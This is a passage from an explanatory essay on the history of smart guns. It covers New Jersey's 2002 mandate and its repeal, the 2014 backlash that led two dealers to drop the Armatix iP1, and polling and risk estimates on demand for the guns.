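The trigger clause also let the industry as a whole avoid the mandate by doing nothing. Miller, the campaigner, came to blame himself. He told Philadelphia's public radio station, WHYY, in its report *A Jersey mystery* that he had accepted the delayed start as a compromise to get the bill passed, and that gun companies had responded by refusing to make the guns, though he was convinced they knew how. Other advocates in the state were by then discussing replacing the trigger with a fixed deadline.

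A fixed deadline would have removed the reason to block the first sale, since the ban would have come anyway, and given manufacturers good reason to get a smart gun ready. But if nobody had built a reliable one by that date, the state would have had to postpone the ban or stop almost all handgun sales. Another possibility was a requirement that no single company could meet alone, like the eight-maker condition in Smith and Wesson's agreement. Nobody would have had to threaten a shop to prevent the ban, although any one of the eight makers could have blocked it by refusing. Whitman's choice between a lock and a smart gun avoided the problem, but it would have given makers little reason to invent anything.

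### How much of the delay the law caused

By 2014, supporters and critics agreed that the law had held back smart guns. Weinberg, by then a state senator, told NPR that its effect was "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do." In 2015, the sponsors argued in a New Jersey Senate Democrats press release, *Bill Marks New Effort to Advance to the Market Personalized Handgun Technology*, that opposition to the law, including threats to store owners, had kept the guns off the market and made it hard for developers to raise money.

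Blocher and Buccafusco list reasons besides the law why investors stayed away from smart guns, which one venture capitalist called "uninvestable." Many funds avoid weapons of any kind, and venture capitalists generally prefer software, which is cheaper to test and easier to expand. Investors in a startup also often hope to sell it to a larger company, but the established gun makers did not want smart guns.

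The dates also weaken the claim that the law drove away the big manufacturers. Colt gave up its smart-gun research in 2000, the year of the Smith and Wesson boycott and two years before McGreevey signed the law. iGun, which had built a working shotgun with a federal grant, shelved it by 2002. FN continued for more than three years after the law passed and stopped in 2006, when its federal grant ended. If the law kept large companies out, it did so mostly by discouraging them from returning.

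The technology was also slow to arrive. Donald Sebastian, who led NJIT's research, described his team's work in 2002 as "a demonstration concept," and researchers there thought a viable prototype would take about two years and another $4 million to $5 million. In 2014 he again expected to solve the engineering problems within two years. NJIT's first prototype had recognized its user 90 percent of the time, which is far too unreliable for self-defense. NJIT's industrial partners, the Australian company Metal Storm and the gun maker Taurus, backed out. Sebastian thought the mandate was premature.

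Blocher and Buccafusco call the law a "catastrophic failure" as an incentive but concede that it is hard to know how much of the delay it caused. They think a small group of determined buyers may be just as much to blame. The two explanations overlap because the law gave those buyers their best argument. The law probably did little harm in its first decade, when no finished product existed to keep off the market, and much more once the iP1 was ready for sale.

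### The Brady lawsuit and the ruling on the iP1

For years almost everyone ignored the law, apparently including the officials who were supposed to carry it out. According to the Associated Press (2014), public records requests turned up no reports from the Attorney General for at least 2004 through 2012. The office may have produced one in 2003 but could not find it.

In May 2014 a New Jersey chapter of the Brady Campaign, a national gun control group, sued to make the Attorney General report. According to Courthouse News, the complaint cited dealers in California and Maryland that had recently offered or received a smart gun. Brady's lawyer, Jonathan Lowy, told the Associated Press that the group was not asking the court to trigger the mandate. Kopel and the NRA saw the suit as an attempt to do so, because a report that the iP1 was available would start the countdown. Lowy's description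 was accurate, since a court could order a report without dictating its conclusion. But the timing must have alarmed gun owners, who had just forced two shops to back down when a gun control group argued in court that smart guns had already reached dealers.

New Jersey's *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014), issued in November, concluded that no personalized handgun was available, because the iP1 did not meet the law's definition. The pistol worked only within 10 inches of its watch, but anyone could fire it within that range. An attacker could take the watch by force or grab the pistol while it was close to the owner's wrist. A timer or a PIN could disable the gun, but nothing in it limited its use to the authorized person while it was enabled. Because the iP1 did not meet the definition, officials never considered whether it was reliable.

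This was a strict reading. The law named radio tags as an acceptable technology, but a tag identifies the watch or ring, not the person wearing it, so most other token designs would probably have failed too. Still, the reading fits the wording of the definition and the original aim of protecting police officers in a struggle. A fingerprint or face reader would have had a better chance, since it accepts a stranger only by mistake.

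Courthouse News reported that Brady dropped its claims and said it was pleased that the state had begun to carry out the law. The ruling also meant that the iP1 would not have set off the ban that its opponents feared. If the Attorney General had published it a year earlier, the two shops could have cited it when the calls started. By November it was too late to help them. It also offered little security to anyone else, because the next report was due in May 2015, and a better gun or a new Attorney General appointed by a new governor could lead to a different answer.

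### Why repeal took five years

In early May 2014, while the Maryland shop was still in the news, Weinberg told Chris Hayes on his MSNBC program that she would move to repeal the law if the NRA, Gun Owners of America and others stopped obstructing the development and sale of smart guns. Salon's *Chris Hayes’ biggest win yet* (2014), an opinion piece hostile to the gun lobby, quotes the exchange. Larry Pratt, the head of Gun Owners of America, came on the show and refused the offer, saying he would not accept repeal as a reward for doing what Weinberg wanted. The NRA did not respond, and in late June Weinberg told NPR that she still had no reply from it.

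The groups had reasons to refuse. The ban was dormant, so repeal would have changed little for gun owners right away, and while the law stood, they could use it to argue against any shop that tried to sell a smart gun. They also could not promise that thousands of angry individuals would stop calling shops. And a later legislature could bring the ban back. In 2016, the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, warned that lawmakers might readopt the old law once a shop had sold a smart gun.

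Weinberg went ahead without a deal. In November 2015 she and Senator Richard Codey, another sponsor of the original law, introduced a bill to repeal the ban and instead require every dealer to stock at least one approved smart gun. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NJ Lawmakers Compromise on Smart Gun Legislation* (2015) reported that they acknowledged the law had backfired. The bill's explanatory statement also said the ban had, in effect, restricted access to smart guns. In their press release, Weinberg still called the law "revolutionary" and credited it with helping to advance the technology.

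By now almost everyone involved wanted the ban gone, but they disagreed about the replacement. An NRA spokesman told the *Inquirer* that the group opposed any attempt to mandate the use or sale of smart guns. In *N.J. Legislators Want to Swap Smart Gun Mandates* (2015), the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, objected to replacing one mandate with another. The NRA asked lawmakers to repeal the old law and drop the new duty on dealers, according to NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Governor Chris Christie Vetoes Misguided “Smart Gun” Legislation* (2016).

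The state Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 15 in December. Governor Chris Christie, then seeking the Republican nomination for president, pocket-vetoed it on January 19, 2016, by letting the session end without signing it. The legislature passed a similar bill that June, and in August he sent it back with the duty on dealers removed. In his message, the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Senate Bill No. 816*, he said that he "wholeheartedly" supported repeal but would not make shops buy guns regardless of demand. The Democratic sponsors could have repealed the ban by accepting his changes, but the bill did not become law. The ban, which neither side still supported, stayed on the books for almost three more years.

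Governor Phil Murphy, a Democrat, signed the repeal of the 2002 law on July 16, 2019. According to Fox 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available*, supporters of the repeal argued that the law had held up sales of smart guns across the country. The new law kept the requirement that dealers offer a smart gun, which gun-rights groups had opposed even though they had asked for the repeal.

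## How pressure on gun shops stopped the Armatix iP1 in 2014

One delivery to one dealer was enough to activate New Jersey's trigger clause, but for eleven years no company had a finished smart pistol to deliver. In 2014 the German company Armatix offered its iP1 to American shops. One shop near Los Angeles and another outside Washington agreed to sell it, but both backed out soon after the news became public because of retailer pressure, meaning complaints, boycotts or threats aimed at a shop to stop it from offering a product to others.

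### The pistol and its watch

The owner of an iP1 types a five-digit PIN into its watch, which unlocks the .22 caliber pistol by radio for up to eight hours. The watch and pistol must stay within 10 inches of each other, and a light on the grip turns green when the gun is ready. The pistol runs on two AAA batteries, which Armatix said would last about 5,000 shots, and it doesn't fire once they are dead. The Daily Herald's *Could smart device revolutionize gun industry?*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, listed the pistol at $1,399 and the watch at $399. The pistol is useless without the watch, so a buyer had to spend $1,798, about three times the price of a Glock.

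Bernd Dietel, who co-owned a maker of electronic locks, founded Armatix in 2004, two years after a school shooting in the German city of Erfurt. His designer, Ernst Mauch, had spent more than 30 years at the gun maker Heckler & Koch. Parloff (2015) reports in *Smart guns*, a Fortune article, that Mauch had testified in a lawsuit over a teenager who accidentally killed a friend with a Heckler & Koch pistol, and that the case left him wondering whether a gun could identify who was holding it.

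Armatix made the iP1 light, with little recoil, because it wanted to sell the pistol to young parents who had never owned a gun and were nervous about having one near children. Mauch said the company had fired more than 250,000 test rounds and that he accepted no more than 10 failures in 10,000. Nobody certifies the reliability of civilian guns in the United States, so buyers would have had to trust his figures. By mid-2013 Armatix had the approvals it needed to sell the pistol in all 50 states, and it started looking for a dealer.

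### Oak Tree Gun Club, February and March 2014

Belinda Padilla, who ran Armatix's American business, moved her office to the Oak Tree Gun Club, one of the largest gun shops and shooting ranges in California, and set up a range there in the company's blue. She told Fortune that scores of customers lined up to try the iP1 on the day after Thanksgiving in 2013, and that nearly all of them filled out a form asking to hear when it arrived. She had photographs of the event, but her account is the only source for the forms.

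By her account the pistol went on sale in mid-February. On February 17 the Washington Post reported that Oak Tree was the only shop in the country selling it. The club's owner, James Mitchell, told the paper that the iP1 "could revolutionize the gun industry."

Angry reviews appeared on the club's Facebook and Yelp pages almost immediately. A second Post story, which the Portland Press Herald reprinted, quoted one person who swore never to return and another who thought Oak Tree owed New Jersey an apology. OutdoorHub's *First American Store to Sell “Smart Gun” Surprised by Protest* (2014) said that some critics were longtime customers. Someone posted Padilla's cellphone number on a gun forum, and someone else posted photographs of the place where she rented a mailbox, according to The New York Times (2014).

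Padilla told Fortune that a friend called two or three days after the first article to say her signs had disappeared. She drove to the club and found her pistol gone from display and her blue range painted green. The sign on the road may have stayed up longer. In *Oak Tree Gun Club and Armatix*, a blog post from March 2014, a customer who shot there several times a week first mentioned on March 12 that the sign was missing.

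By then the club was denying that it had ever offered the gun. On March 3 Mitchell's daughter Betsy, who ran the club's firearm sales, wrote on Facebook that her father had been talking about a different Armatix product, a sensor system for shooting ranges, and that the club had never agreed to buy that either. She told a gun-rights website that the shop had never carried the pistol. The Post responded by publishing a photograph that appeared to show the iP1 on sale, along with more of its interview with Mitchell. According to Grand View Outdoors' *California gun store bails on smart gun after complaints*, Mitchell said in the interview that he had worked with Armatix for about a year and that his club was a logical place to start because it was one of the biggest dealers in the state.

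A year later Mitchell told Fortune that somebody from Armatix had photographed the gun in the cabinet to make it look as if it was for sale. That would explain the photograph, but not what he had told the Post. The shop very likely did offer the iP1, but none of these accounts mentions a buyer.

It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from organizations. According to Fox News, Padilla told the Post that Mitchell canceled a television interview after gun-rights groups phoned him, but only she has described those calls. An NRA spokesman told Fortune that none of the group's senior national officers had contacted Oak Tree, though he would not vouch for its 500 employees and five million members.

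### Engage Armament, May 2014

Padilla's next dealer was Andy Raymond, co-owner of Engage Armament in Rockville, Maryland. Raymond sold assault-style rifles, admired Mauch's designs and had campaigned against Maryland's new gun laws. Those laws had hurt his business, and he hoped the iP1 would bring in people who were undecided about owning a gun. He had some doubts about the pistol. He later recalled in WHYY's *That time a Second Amendment advocate agreed to sell a ‘smart gun’* that it jammed easily at the range, although Armatix had not supplied the right ammunition.

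The Maryland dealer knew what had happened in California. "If the same reaction happens here, we'll be out of business," he told the Post, according to ABA Journal's *Maryland gun dealer drops plan to sell 'smart gun'*.

On Thursday, May 1, the Post published Raymond's plan, and he recorded an interview with Chris Hayes of MSNBC. Gun-rights blogs spread the news, and people began calling the shop. Raymond said that one caller told his staff the shop would burn down and another told him he would get what was coming to him. Late that night, sitting at a table with a bottle of liquor and surrounded by rifles, he filmed a 13-minute video promising not to sell the iP1. He stayed in the shop until 3 a.m. and came back at 6 to guard it. On Friday he took the video off Facebook. When reporters asked the NRA that day about Weinberg's conditional offer to repeal the New Jersey law, its chief lobbyist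 said only that the group wanted full repeal.

The video and the reversal are well documented. So is the anger, since much of it was public, but its scale is less certain. The Irish Times' *Maryland arms store drops plans to sell ‘smart guns’ after threats*, a Reuters report from that Friday, mentioned hundreds of phone calls. Four years later Raymond told WHYY that he got about 4,000 calls and emails in a day, which would be almost three a minute for 24 hours. Either most of them were emails or he later overestimated the number.

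Raymond is the only source for the threats he described. The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights website, complained that the Post had not said who made them, or when or how. It asked for proof because the story made gun owners look like bullies. The Post's next story reported what the callers said, but only from Raymond's account. Still, he probably did receive threats, because accusing his own side could only lose him customers, and strangers had already hounded Padilla in California. Parloff wrote that both dealers received death threats, but the reports about Oak Tree give no details of any.

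Raymond is also the only source for the lasting damage to his shop. He told WHYY that some customers never came back and that people now took him for an "anti-gun gun dealer," but he gave no sales figures. He also said he would rather be shot with an iP1 than sell one again. Still, some regulars stood by him, according to Fox News' *Maryland gun dealer drops plans to sell smart gun after backlash*, and a man from New Jersey promised on Facebook to visit and buy something.

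### What the protesters and Raymond argued

The protesters objected mainly because of the New Jersey law. NRA-ILA said in 2015 that gun owners had opposed both sales because the sales would have triggered it. Many also expected other legislatures to pass similar laws. California's bill had passed the state Senate in 2013, and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a federal one in February 2014, the same month the iP1 went on display at Oak Tree. Other protesters thought a gun with batteries would fail when they needed it.

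Some people objected to any Armatix presence. The Oak Tree customer with the blog was surprised that the club would even rent the company an office, because he thought the technology would help politicians take away people's rights. Parloff argued that the New Jersey law was never the whole issue, since many gun groups had opposed smart guns before anyone thought of the law.

Raymond answered that people who believe in the right to own guns should not try to keep a gun off the shelves. He compared his critics to people who want to ban the AR-15 rifle. He also thought they were hurting their own cause, because every new gun owner was a potential ally. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, agreed that smart guns might attract people who had never owned a gun, and was wary of the guns for that reason.

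The trigger clause weakened Raymond's argument, because a sale in Rockville could have taken away New Jersey residents' choice of pistol. He seems not to have realized this at first. According to Grand View Outdoors, he said in his video that he had thought the iP1 was already on sale, so nothing he did would matter. But Oak Tree now insisted that it had never sold the gun, which made him look like the first dealer in the country to sell it. He apologized to the people of New Jersey and said he hadn't known that he would be "screwing you over."

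The Maryland dealer said there had been no national effort to overturn the gun laws in Maryland and New Jersey, but there was one to shut him down (Keyes 2014, *Under Fire, Maryland Dealer Drops Plans To Sell Smart Gun*, NPR). Opponents stopped his shop in one day, while repealing a law in New Jersey takes a majority of the legislature and the governor's signature.

### Why the pressure worked

A gun shop stocks many models and earns little from any new one. Suppose a shop made $300 on each iP1 and sold 40 in a year, earning $12,000. If it also made $400 a year from each regular customer on ammunition, range time and other guns, losing 30 regulars would wipe out that gain. These figures are invented, but shops did face this risk. In the late 1990s an NRA affiliate in New Jersey attacked Colt over its smart-gun research and called for a boycott. The group backed down, but one major Colt dealer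 still lost $1.5 million in sales of the brand, a fifth of its total, according to Parloff.

Shops are also easy to reach. They publish their addresses and phone numbers, and anyone can leave a review without ever having been inside. A protester in another state could take part by phone. The owner couldn't tell which callers were regulars who would really leave, so he had to take all of them seriously. At least one critic, the blogger, was still shooting at Oak Tree a year later. He decided to spend less there only after a manager kept him waiting to use the trap range.

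The people who might have wanted an iP1 had no comparable way to make themselves heard. Many would have been buying their first gun, so they had no favorite shop to encourage and no reason to read gun forums. Padilla told the Times that people emailed her all the time to ask where they could buy the pistol, but after strangers published her number, she could not be sure which were customers and which wanted to harass her. Even sincere emails to Padilla did not help Mitchell or Raymond, who heard mostly from the gun's opponents.

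The shops withdrew the iP1 before anyone could learn whether it would sell. Most of the protesters were presumably never going to buy one, but they were customers for other guns, and they used that business to keep other people from buying it. Lawrence Keane of the NSSF described the Oak Tree episode differently, telling the Times that Armatix tried to put a product on the market "and the market reacted." But when buyers dislike a product, a shop usually finds out because it doesn't sell. Blocher and Buccafusco write that other retailers have since been unwilling to stock smart guns for fear of the same pressure from customers.

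The next dealer to try was less exposed to pressure than the first two. In January 2015 a gunsmith in Nebraska began offering the iP1 through a website, smartgunz.com, to other licensed dealers, who could pass it on to their customers. He gave Fortune only his first name, Doug, and would not identify his town, because he wanted to protect his ordinary gun business. The New Jersey Attorney General had already found that the iP1 did not qualify under the law, so the protesters' main argument no longer applied to this gun, but Doug evidently didn't expect that to protect him.

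### What became of Armatix

Doug said he had sold some pistols but not how many. The Truth About Guns tried to buy one from the only American seller and failed. Forgotten Weapons' *Armatix iP1*, by a firearms historian, concludes that the pistol never sold commercially in significant numbers and that the only examples in the country appear to be those Armatix brought in for marketing and demonstrations. This seems to conflict with Doug's account, but by either account very few Americans bought one.

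Mauch left Armatix in April 2015. The next month the company entered a court-supervised restructuring in Germany, according to Parloff's *Smart gun leader is in chapter-11 style restructuring* (2015). Armatix was supposed to be a main presenter at a smart-gun fair for police in New Rochelle, New York, but the custodian in charge of its finances refused to pay for the trip. The company said it was not insolvent and would keep operating.

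Armatix was losing money long before the American protests. Its accounts appear to show losses of €11 million in 2011 and €3 million in 2012. The company had told researchers working for the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, that it had sales in Europe and Asia, but the Post described the response in Europe as tepid. It had also struggled to interest other manufacturers. Deutsche Welle reported that Armatix had accused Heckler & Koch, which held a license for its safety system, of conspiring with competitors to keep the technology off the market until the patent ran out. Armatix badly needed a new market, and the American launch was meant to open one.

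By October 2016, Armatix planned to bring back the iP1 for use at shooting ranges, then release a 9mm pistol, the iP9, in mid-2017 for about $1,365 (Mearian, 2016, *German arms maker Armatix to release second smart gun in U.S*). The chief executive, Wolfgang Tweraser, blamed the failure of 2014 on an American salesperson who, he said, had not made clear that the iP1 was never meant to replace ordinary guns. He also called the iP1 more of a practice weapon that was not intended for self-defense, although Mauch had described it to Fortune as a pistol for worried parents.

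The iP9 fixed two of the iP1's weaknesses by using a more popular caliber and replacing the watch with a fingerprint reader. But the fingerprint reader also made it riskier for a shop to sell, because the iP9 might well have met the definition in New Jersey's law, which the iP1 had not. That law was still in force, and The Truth About Guns joked that no retailer wanted to be "that guy" who triggered it and faced a total boycott. The iP9 does not appear to have reached American shops.

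The iP1's reputation did not recover. An NRA magazine tested it in November 2015, and America's 1st Freedom's *New York Daily News Wants Cops To Be “Smart” Gun’s Guinea Pigs* (2017) described it as having been "maddeningly unreliable." Tweraser said the technology had not failed once in three years of testing, though neither side was neutral. In July 2017 a security researcher showed that the pistol's lock could be defeated, and readers of Schneier on Security (2017) discussed the demonstration at length.

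### Whether the iP1 would have sold without the protests

Some people would probably have bought the iP1. People lined up to shoot it at Oak Tree, and others wrote to Padilla asking for one. Parents who wanted a gun in the house but feared what a child might do with it had no similar alternative. But people can try a pistol or fill out a form without committing to buy one, and survey estimates of how many Americans would buy a smart gun vary widely.

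The price and caliber would have put off many of these people. Texas Fish & Game's *Why “Smart Guns” won’t transform firearms industry* (April 2014) predicted that Armatix would fail both because the NRA opposed smart guns and because gun buyers didn't want them. The lack of demand could have been enough. For $1,798, a nervous parent could buy an ordinary 9mm pistol and a good safe, and have money left over. A first-time buyer would probably also have asked the dealer for advice, and few dealers would have recommended a .22 for self-defense.

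Sales to a few enthusiasts would not have been enough for Armatix, which lost roughly $19 million over 2011 and 2012 at the exchange rates of the time. Even if it had made $1,000 on every iP1 after production costs and the dealer's share, which is a generous assumption, it would have had to sell 19,000 pistols to earn that back. Smith and Wesson made that many handguns in less than two months in 2001, but it was the country's best-known brand and sold them for far less. A few hundred or a few thousand sales a year seems a more realistic guess for the iP1, too few to save the company.

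Even modest sales, however, would have shown how the pistol held up in ordinary homes and whether its buyers were the parents it was designed for. A dealer who had sold 50 without trouble could have reassured the next dealer. Because the shops backed out, Armatix had no such record to show dealers, police departments or investors when it tried to sell the iP9.

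## Whether gun owners wanted the technology

Shops dropped the iP1 before anyone could see how many people would buy it, so most evidence about demand for smart guns comes from surveys. Pollsters asked Americans about the idea at least seven times between 2013 and 2023, and depending on the question, between 14 and 59 percent of adults seemed willing to buy one. More gun owners liked the idea than would pay for it. About one in five expected to pay the price researchers named. The product's drawbacks would therefore have kept most owners away even without the political fight. But a fifth of American gun owners is millions of people, and the fight over mandates helped keep smart guns from them.

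### What the pollsters asked

The gun industry's poll was the most discouraging. McKeon & Associates questioned more than 1,200 adults for the NSSF in October 2013, according to its *Americans Doubt Reliability of 'Smart Guns'*. Only 20 percent were familiar with efforts to develop smart guns. After hearing that the guns would depend on a battery, 74 percent of all respondents and 84 percent of gun owners said they would not be reliable. McKeon seems to have asked about buying one after the reliability question.

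Other pollsters described the guns more favorably. Burles (2015), in *Smart Gun Poll*, presented an online survey in which Penn Schoen Berland asked people with a gun at home about swapping it for a "new, safer" smart gun. Wolfson and colleagues (2016), in the *American Journal of Public Health*, asked about a "childproof" gun. The Trace (2016), a news site that covers gun violence, pointed out that Wolfson and colleagues never used the term "smart gun."

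Crifasi and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University held focus groups with Texas gun owners before writing their survey questions. For their 2019 study, they surveyed about 1,500 gun owners across the country and, unlike in the other surveys, told them what the technology would cost. The polling company Morning Consult ran its survey in March 2022. Premise (2023) surveyed volunteers who had signed up through its phone app, and they may differ from other gun owners.

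| Survey | Who answered | Question | Price stated | Favorable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKeon, 2013 | Over 1,200 adults | Likely to buy a smart gun? | No | 14% |
| Penn Schoen Berland, 2015 | Gun households among 800 adults | Would consider swapping current guns? | No | 40% |
| Wolfson, 2016 | 3,949 adults | Willing to buy a "childproof" gun? | No | 59% of adults, 43% of owners |
| Crifasi, 2019 | About 1,500 owners | Likely to pay extra for smart features? | $300 extra | 19% |
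| Morning Consult, 2022 | Adults | Comfortable using a smart gun? | None reported | 45% of adults, 55% of owners |
| Premise, 2023 | 757 owners among 2,757 adults | Interested in buying a fingerprint gun? | No | 58% of owners (23% "very") |

The Wolfson figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016), and the Crifasi figures from The Trace.

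### Why the answers differ so much

McKeon and Wolfson both questioned the general public, so gun ownership doesn't explain the widest gap, between 14 and 59 percent. But McKeon asked how likely people were to buy a smart gun, and someone who never intends to own a gun should answer "not likely" even if smart guns are excellent. Wolfson's question was closer to asking which gun people would choose if they were buying one. Wolfson's word "childproof" also implies the lock works, while McKeon's respondents had just heard about the battery.

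In Wolfson's survey, 43 percent of gun owners were willing to buy a smart gun, compared with 19 percent in Crifasi's. Price probably explains much of the difference, since more than half of Crifasi's respondents had reservations about the extra cost. A $300 premium was also optimistic, because an iP1 with its watch had cost about $1,200 more than a Glock.

Gizmodo's *Firearm Enthusiasts Are Warming Up to Smart Guns* (2022) compared Morning Consult's 55 percent with Crifasi's results and concluded that owners were changing their minds. That doesn't follow, because a person can be comfortable using a smart gun without wanting to buy one. Keane (2022), in *Don't Believe the Hype. Smart Gun Tech Still Not Ready for Primetime*, made a similar objection for the NSSF and added that 54 percent of adults were not interested in smart guns. He also cited a figure of 5 percent from "NSSF's polling in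 2019," but this was almost certainly Crifasi's result for the share of owners who were very likely to buy a smart gun. That June, NSSF (2019) had attributed the same number to a newly released survey that it said confirmed its own.

Morning Consult also asked adults about ordinary guns. According to the summary quoted in Bearing Arms' *Media claims massive support for "smart guns"* (2022), 46 percent were interested in using one, compared with 43 percent for a smart gun. "Interested" is vague, but equally vague for both guns, so the general public seems to have found them about equally attractive. The poll is weaker evidence about sales, because people who already own guns buy most of the new ones.

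The sponsors had opposite interests. The NSSF represents companies that sell ordinary guns, while public health researchers tend to hope that smart guns will save lives. Crifasi told The Trace that her low numbers disappointed her, which makes them more believable. iGun's conclusion also went against its own interest. According to Greene, the company shelved its smart shotgun because its market research showed limited demand.

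### From stated interest to sales

People can tell a pollster they would buy a smart gun without having to buy one, so surveys are better at showing what puts people off than at predicting sales. But even the pessimistic figures allow for enough buyers to support a small company. If roughly 80 million Americans own guns, the 5 percent who were very likely to buy a smart gun would be 4 million people. Armatix needed to sell about 19,000 pistols, and would have done so if one in 200 of those people had bought one.

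Deposits are better evidence of demand than survey answers because customers have to pay money. Biofire (2025) told a Massachusetts commission that it had received thousands of deposits since April 2023, which shows real demand but is far short of 4 million.

In Crifasi's survey, owners who already stored their guns safely were 50 percent more likely to buy a smart gun than owners who didn't. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the people who most need a control tend to avoid products that have it. The effect is moderate. Suppose half of all owners store their guns safely, and 15 percent of the careless half would buy a smart gun. Then 22.5 percent of the careful half would buy one, and careless owners would still make up 40 percent of the buyers.

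In Premise's survey, people with a loaded gun within reach at home were just as interested in buying a fingerprint gun as owners in general, at 58 percent. But Premise didn't give respondents a price, and owners who store their guns carelessly may lose interest sooner than others once they have to pay for safety.

### When a refusal outweighs the benefit

Seventy percent of Crifasi's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about reliability, more than were concerned about cost. Keane wrote that a phone that fails to recognize its owner is an inconvenience, but if a gun doesn't unlock when you need it, "you could be dead." Pew Research Center's *For Most U.S. Gun Owners, Protection Is the Main Reason They Own* (2023) found that most owners have a gun mainly for protection, so a lock that failed in an emergency would defeat their main reason for owning one.

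The technology's reliability was also in doubt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that a gun's heat and pressure can complicate biometric readings. Keane described a demonstration in which a pistol from the startup LodeStar fired once but did not fire again when the shooter kept pulling the trigger.

A buyer still has to weigh this risk against the deaths that the lock would prevent. Let *b* be the chance in a given year that an unauthorized person would kill someone with the household's gun if it had no lock. Let *d* be the chance that the owner needs to fire in self-defense, *r* the share of those occasions on which the lock fails to unlock, and *f* the chance that such a failure results in a death. If the lock stops every unauthorized user, it prevents more deaths than it causes when *b* > *d* × *r* × *f*.

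Suppose *d* is 1 in 10,000 and *f* is one half. In a million households, 100 owners would need to fire each year, and if the lock refused all of them, 50 people would die. The table applies this to three invented households. Its numbers are lives per million such households per year, and the last three columns subtract the lives lost to refusals.

| Household | Lives the lock saves | Net, 1 refusal in 10,000 | Net, 1 in 100 | Net, 1 in 10 |
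|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager at home, gun unlocked | 20 | +20.0 | +19.5 | +15.0 |
| No children, gun in a drawer, frequent burglaries | 4 | +4.0 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| No children, gun in a safe | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −4.9 |

The figure of 4 is based on the assumption that burglars take the gun from one household in 250 each year and that one stolen gun in 1,000 later kills someone. The refusal rates come from Kodiak, which claimed 1 in 10,000 for its fingerprint lock, and from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, whose first prototype failed to recognize its user 1 time in 10.

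On these numbers, the reliability objection is right for the owner with a safe, unless the lock is extremely reliable. It is wrong for the family with the teenager, who would be better off with a smart gun as long as it failed on fewer than 40 percent of the occasions when they needed to fire it. Those occasions are rare, but the risk of the teenager using an ordinary gun is there every day.

Many owners would dispute the first assumption. Someone who bought a gun for protection might put the chance of needing it at 1 in 500, 20 times the assumed figure. If a smart gun failed to fire 1 time in 100, 10 people per million households would then die as a result. The family with the teenager would still benefit from a smart gun, but the household that fears burglary would not. That household also has a selfish reason to prefer an ordinary gun, because the people saved after a theft are mostly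 strangers, while the person who dies when the gun fails to fire is probably the owner or a relative.

Owners can also misjudge which kind of household they live in. More than a third of adults in gun households said in early 2025 that they did not lock up all their guns, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Over 1 in 3 Adults in Households With Guns Do Not Store*. Some of them presumably have children they trust not to touch a gun.

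The family with the teenager could also get most of the benefit from an ordinary gun and a safe. But a safe takes time to open, and one with a fingerprint reader can fail to recognize its owner, just as a smart gun can. LodeStar's chief executive, Gareth Glaser, said his company's $900 pistol would cost only slightly more than an ordinary gun and a biometric safe.

Buyers could not know what refusal rate to expect, because no maker had published good data for a complete gun. Greene mentions an Army procedure for testing a handgun's reliability that requires firing at least 6,000 rounds. If a smart gun completed 6,000 rounds without a failure, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 2,000. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to include frightened people with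 wet hands, because a lock that works for calm shooters at a range may not work for them.

Police officers had more reason than most gun owners to want a smart gun, since attackers sometimes take their pistols, but they also draw their guns more often. Sandia National Laboratories surveyed police in the 1990s and turned their concerns into a list of requirements, the first of which was that the technology "must not significantly reduce the reliability" of the gun. Greene points out that almost no smart guns existed for the officers to try, so they were not judging a real product.

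The NSSF still used the survey to argue against smart guns for civilians. In its *America's Love of Technology Meets Firearms in an Imperfect Union* (2013), Keane wrote that neither the police nor the military was asking for the technology, and he saw no reason for civilians to feel differently. New Jersey's exemption for police guns made his argument more persuasive. The argument is good for someone who wants a gun only for self-defense but weaker for parents, because Sandia asked officers about guns on duty, not guns kept at home.

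### Rejecting the mandate but not the gun

In 2014 YouGov found that gun owners called smart guns a good idea by 47 percent to 36 percent, but opposed a law like New Jersey's by 56 percent to 24 percent. At least a fifth of owners therefore opposed such a law without calling the guns a bad idea.

Support for letting shops sell smart guns was much higher. In Crifasi's survey, 79 percent of owners supported shops stocking them alongside ordinary guns. Burles's slides appear to show that 87 percent of people in gun households agreed that dealers should be allowed to sell them, although the labels are confusing. The people who called Oak Tree and Engage Armament to stop them from selling the iP1 probably did not speak for most gun owners. However, Burles's question didn't mention that a sale could lead to a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey, and some people might have answered differently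 if it had.

The writer at Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site, took the same position. He doubted that smart guns worked and thought the companies had misled the public, but he wrote that he wouldn't care about the guns if they were "just another product on the market." He objected to people who wanted smart guns to be the only guns for sale.

The NRA and the NSSF say this is their position too. In NRA-ILA's *Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of So-called Smart Guns* (2013), the NRA said it did not oppose new technology, only mandates for expensive and unreliable features. It also warned that the issue could lead to a ban on all guns without the device. Keane went further that December, promising that the NSSF would not oppose research or "any company's marketing efforts" if a smart gun came to market.

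Their lobbying fits these statements. Both groups fought New Jersey's ban and the later requirement that dealers stock a smart gun, but there is no sign that either tried to outlaw smart guns. There is also no good evidence that their national offices organized the calls to the two shops. Both groups had reason to expect more mandates. NRA-ILA's *It’s Operating Perfectly* (2022) quoted Joe Biden's campaign promise to put the country on a path to 100 percent smart guns.

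According to Smoking Gun, the NRA has claimed that smart guns may collect data on their owners, and that someone could track the guns or switch them off remotely. Those objections apply even when the buyer chooses the gun freely. The NRA affiliate also called for a boycott of Colt before New Jersey had a mandate, though people there were already proposing one.

Keane's promise was tested less than three months later, when protesters drove the iP1 pistol out of Oak Tree. He said that the market had reacted. He had not promised to defend a shop from its customers, so he didn't break his word. But a group that wanted buyers to decide for themselves could have objected when protesters decided for them, and the accounts of the two protests include no such objection from the NSSF or the NRA.

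### Doubts among supporters of gun control

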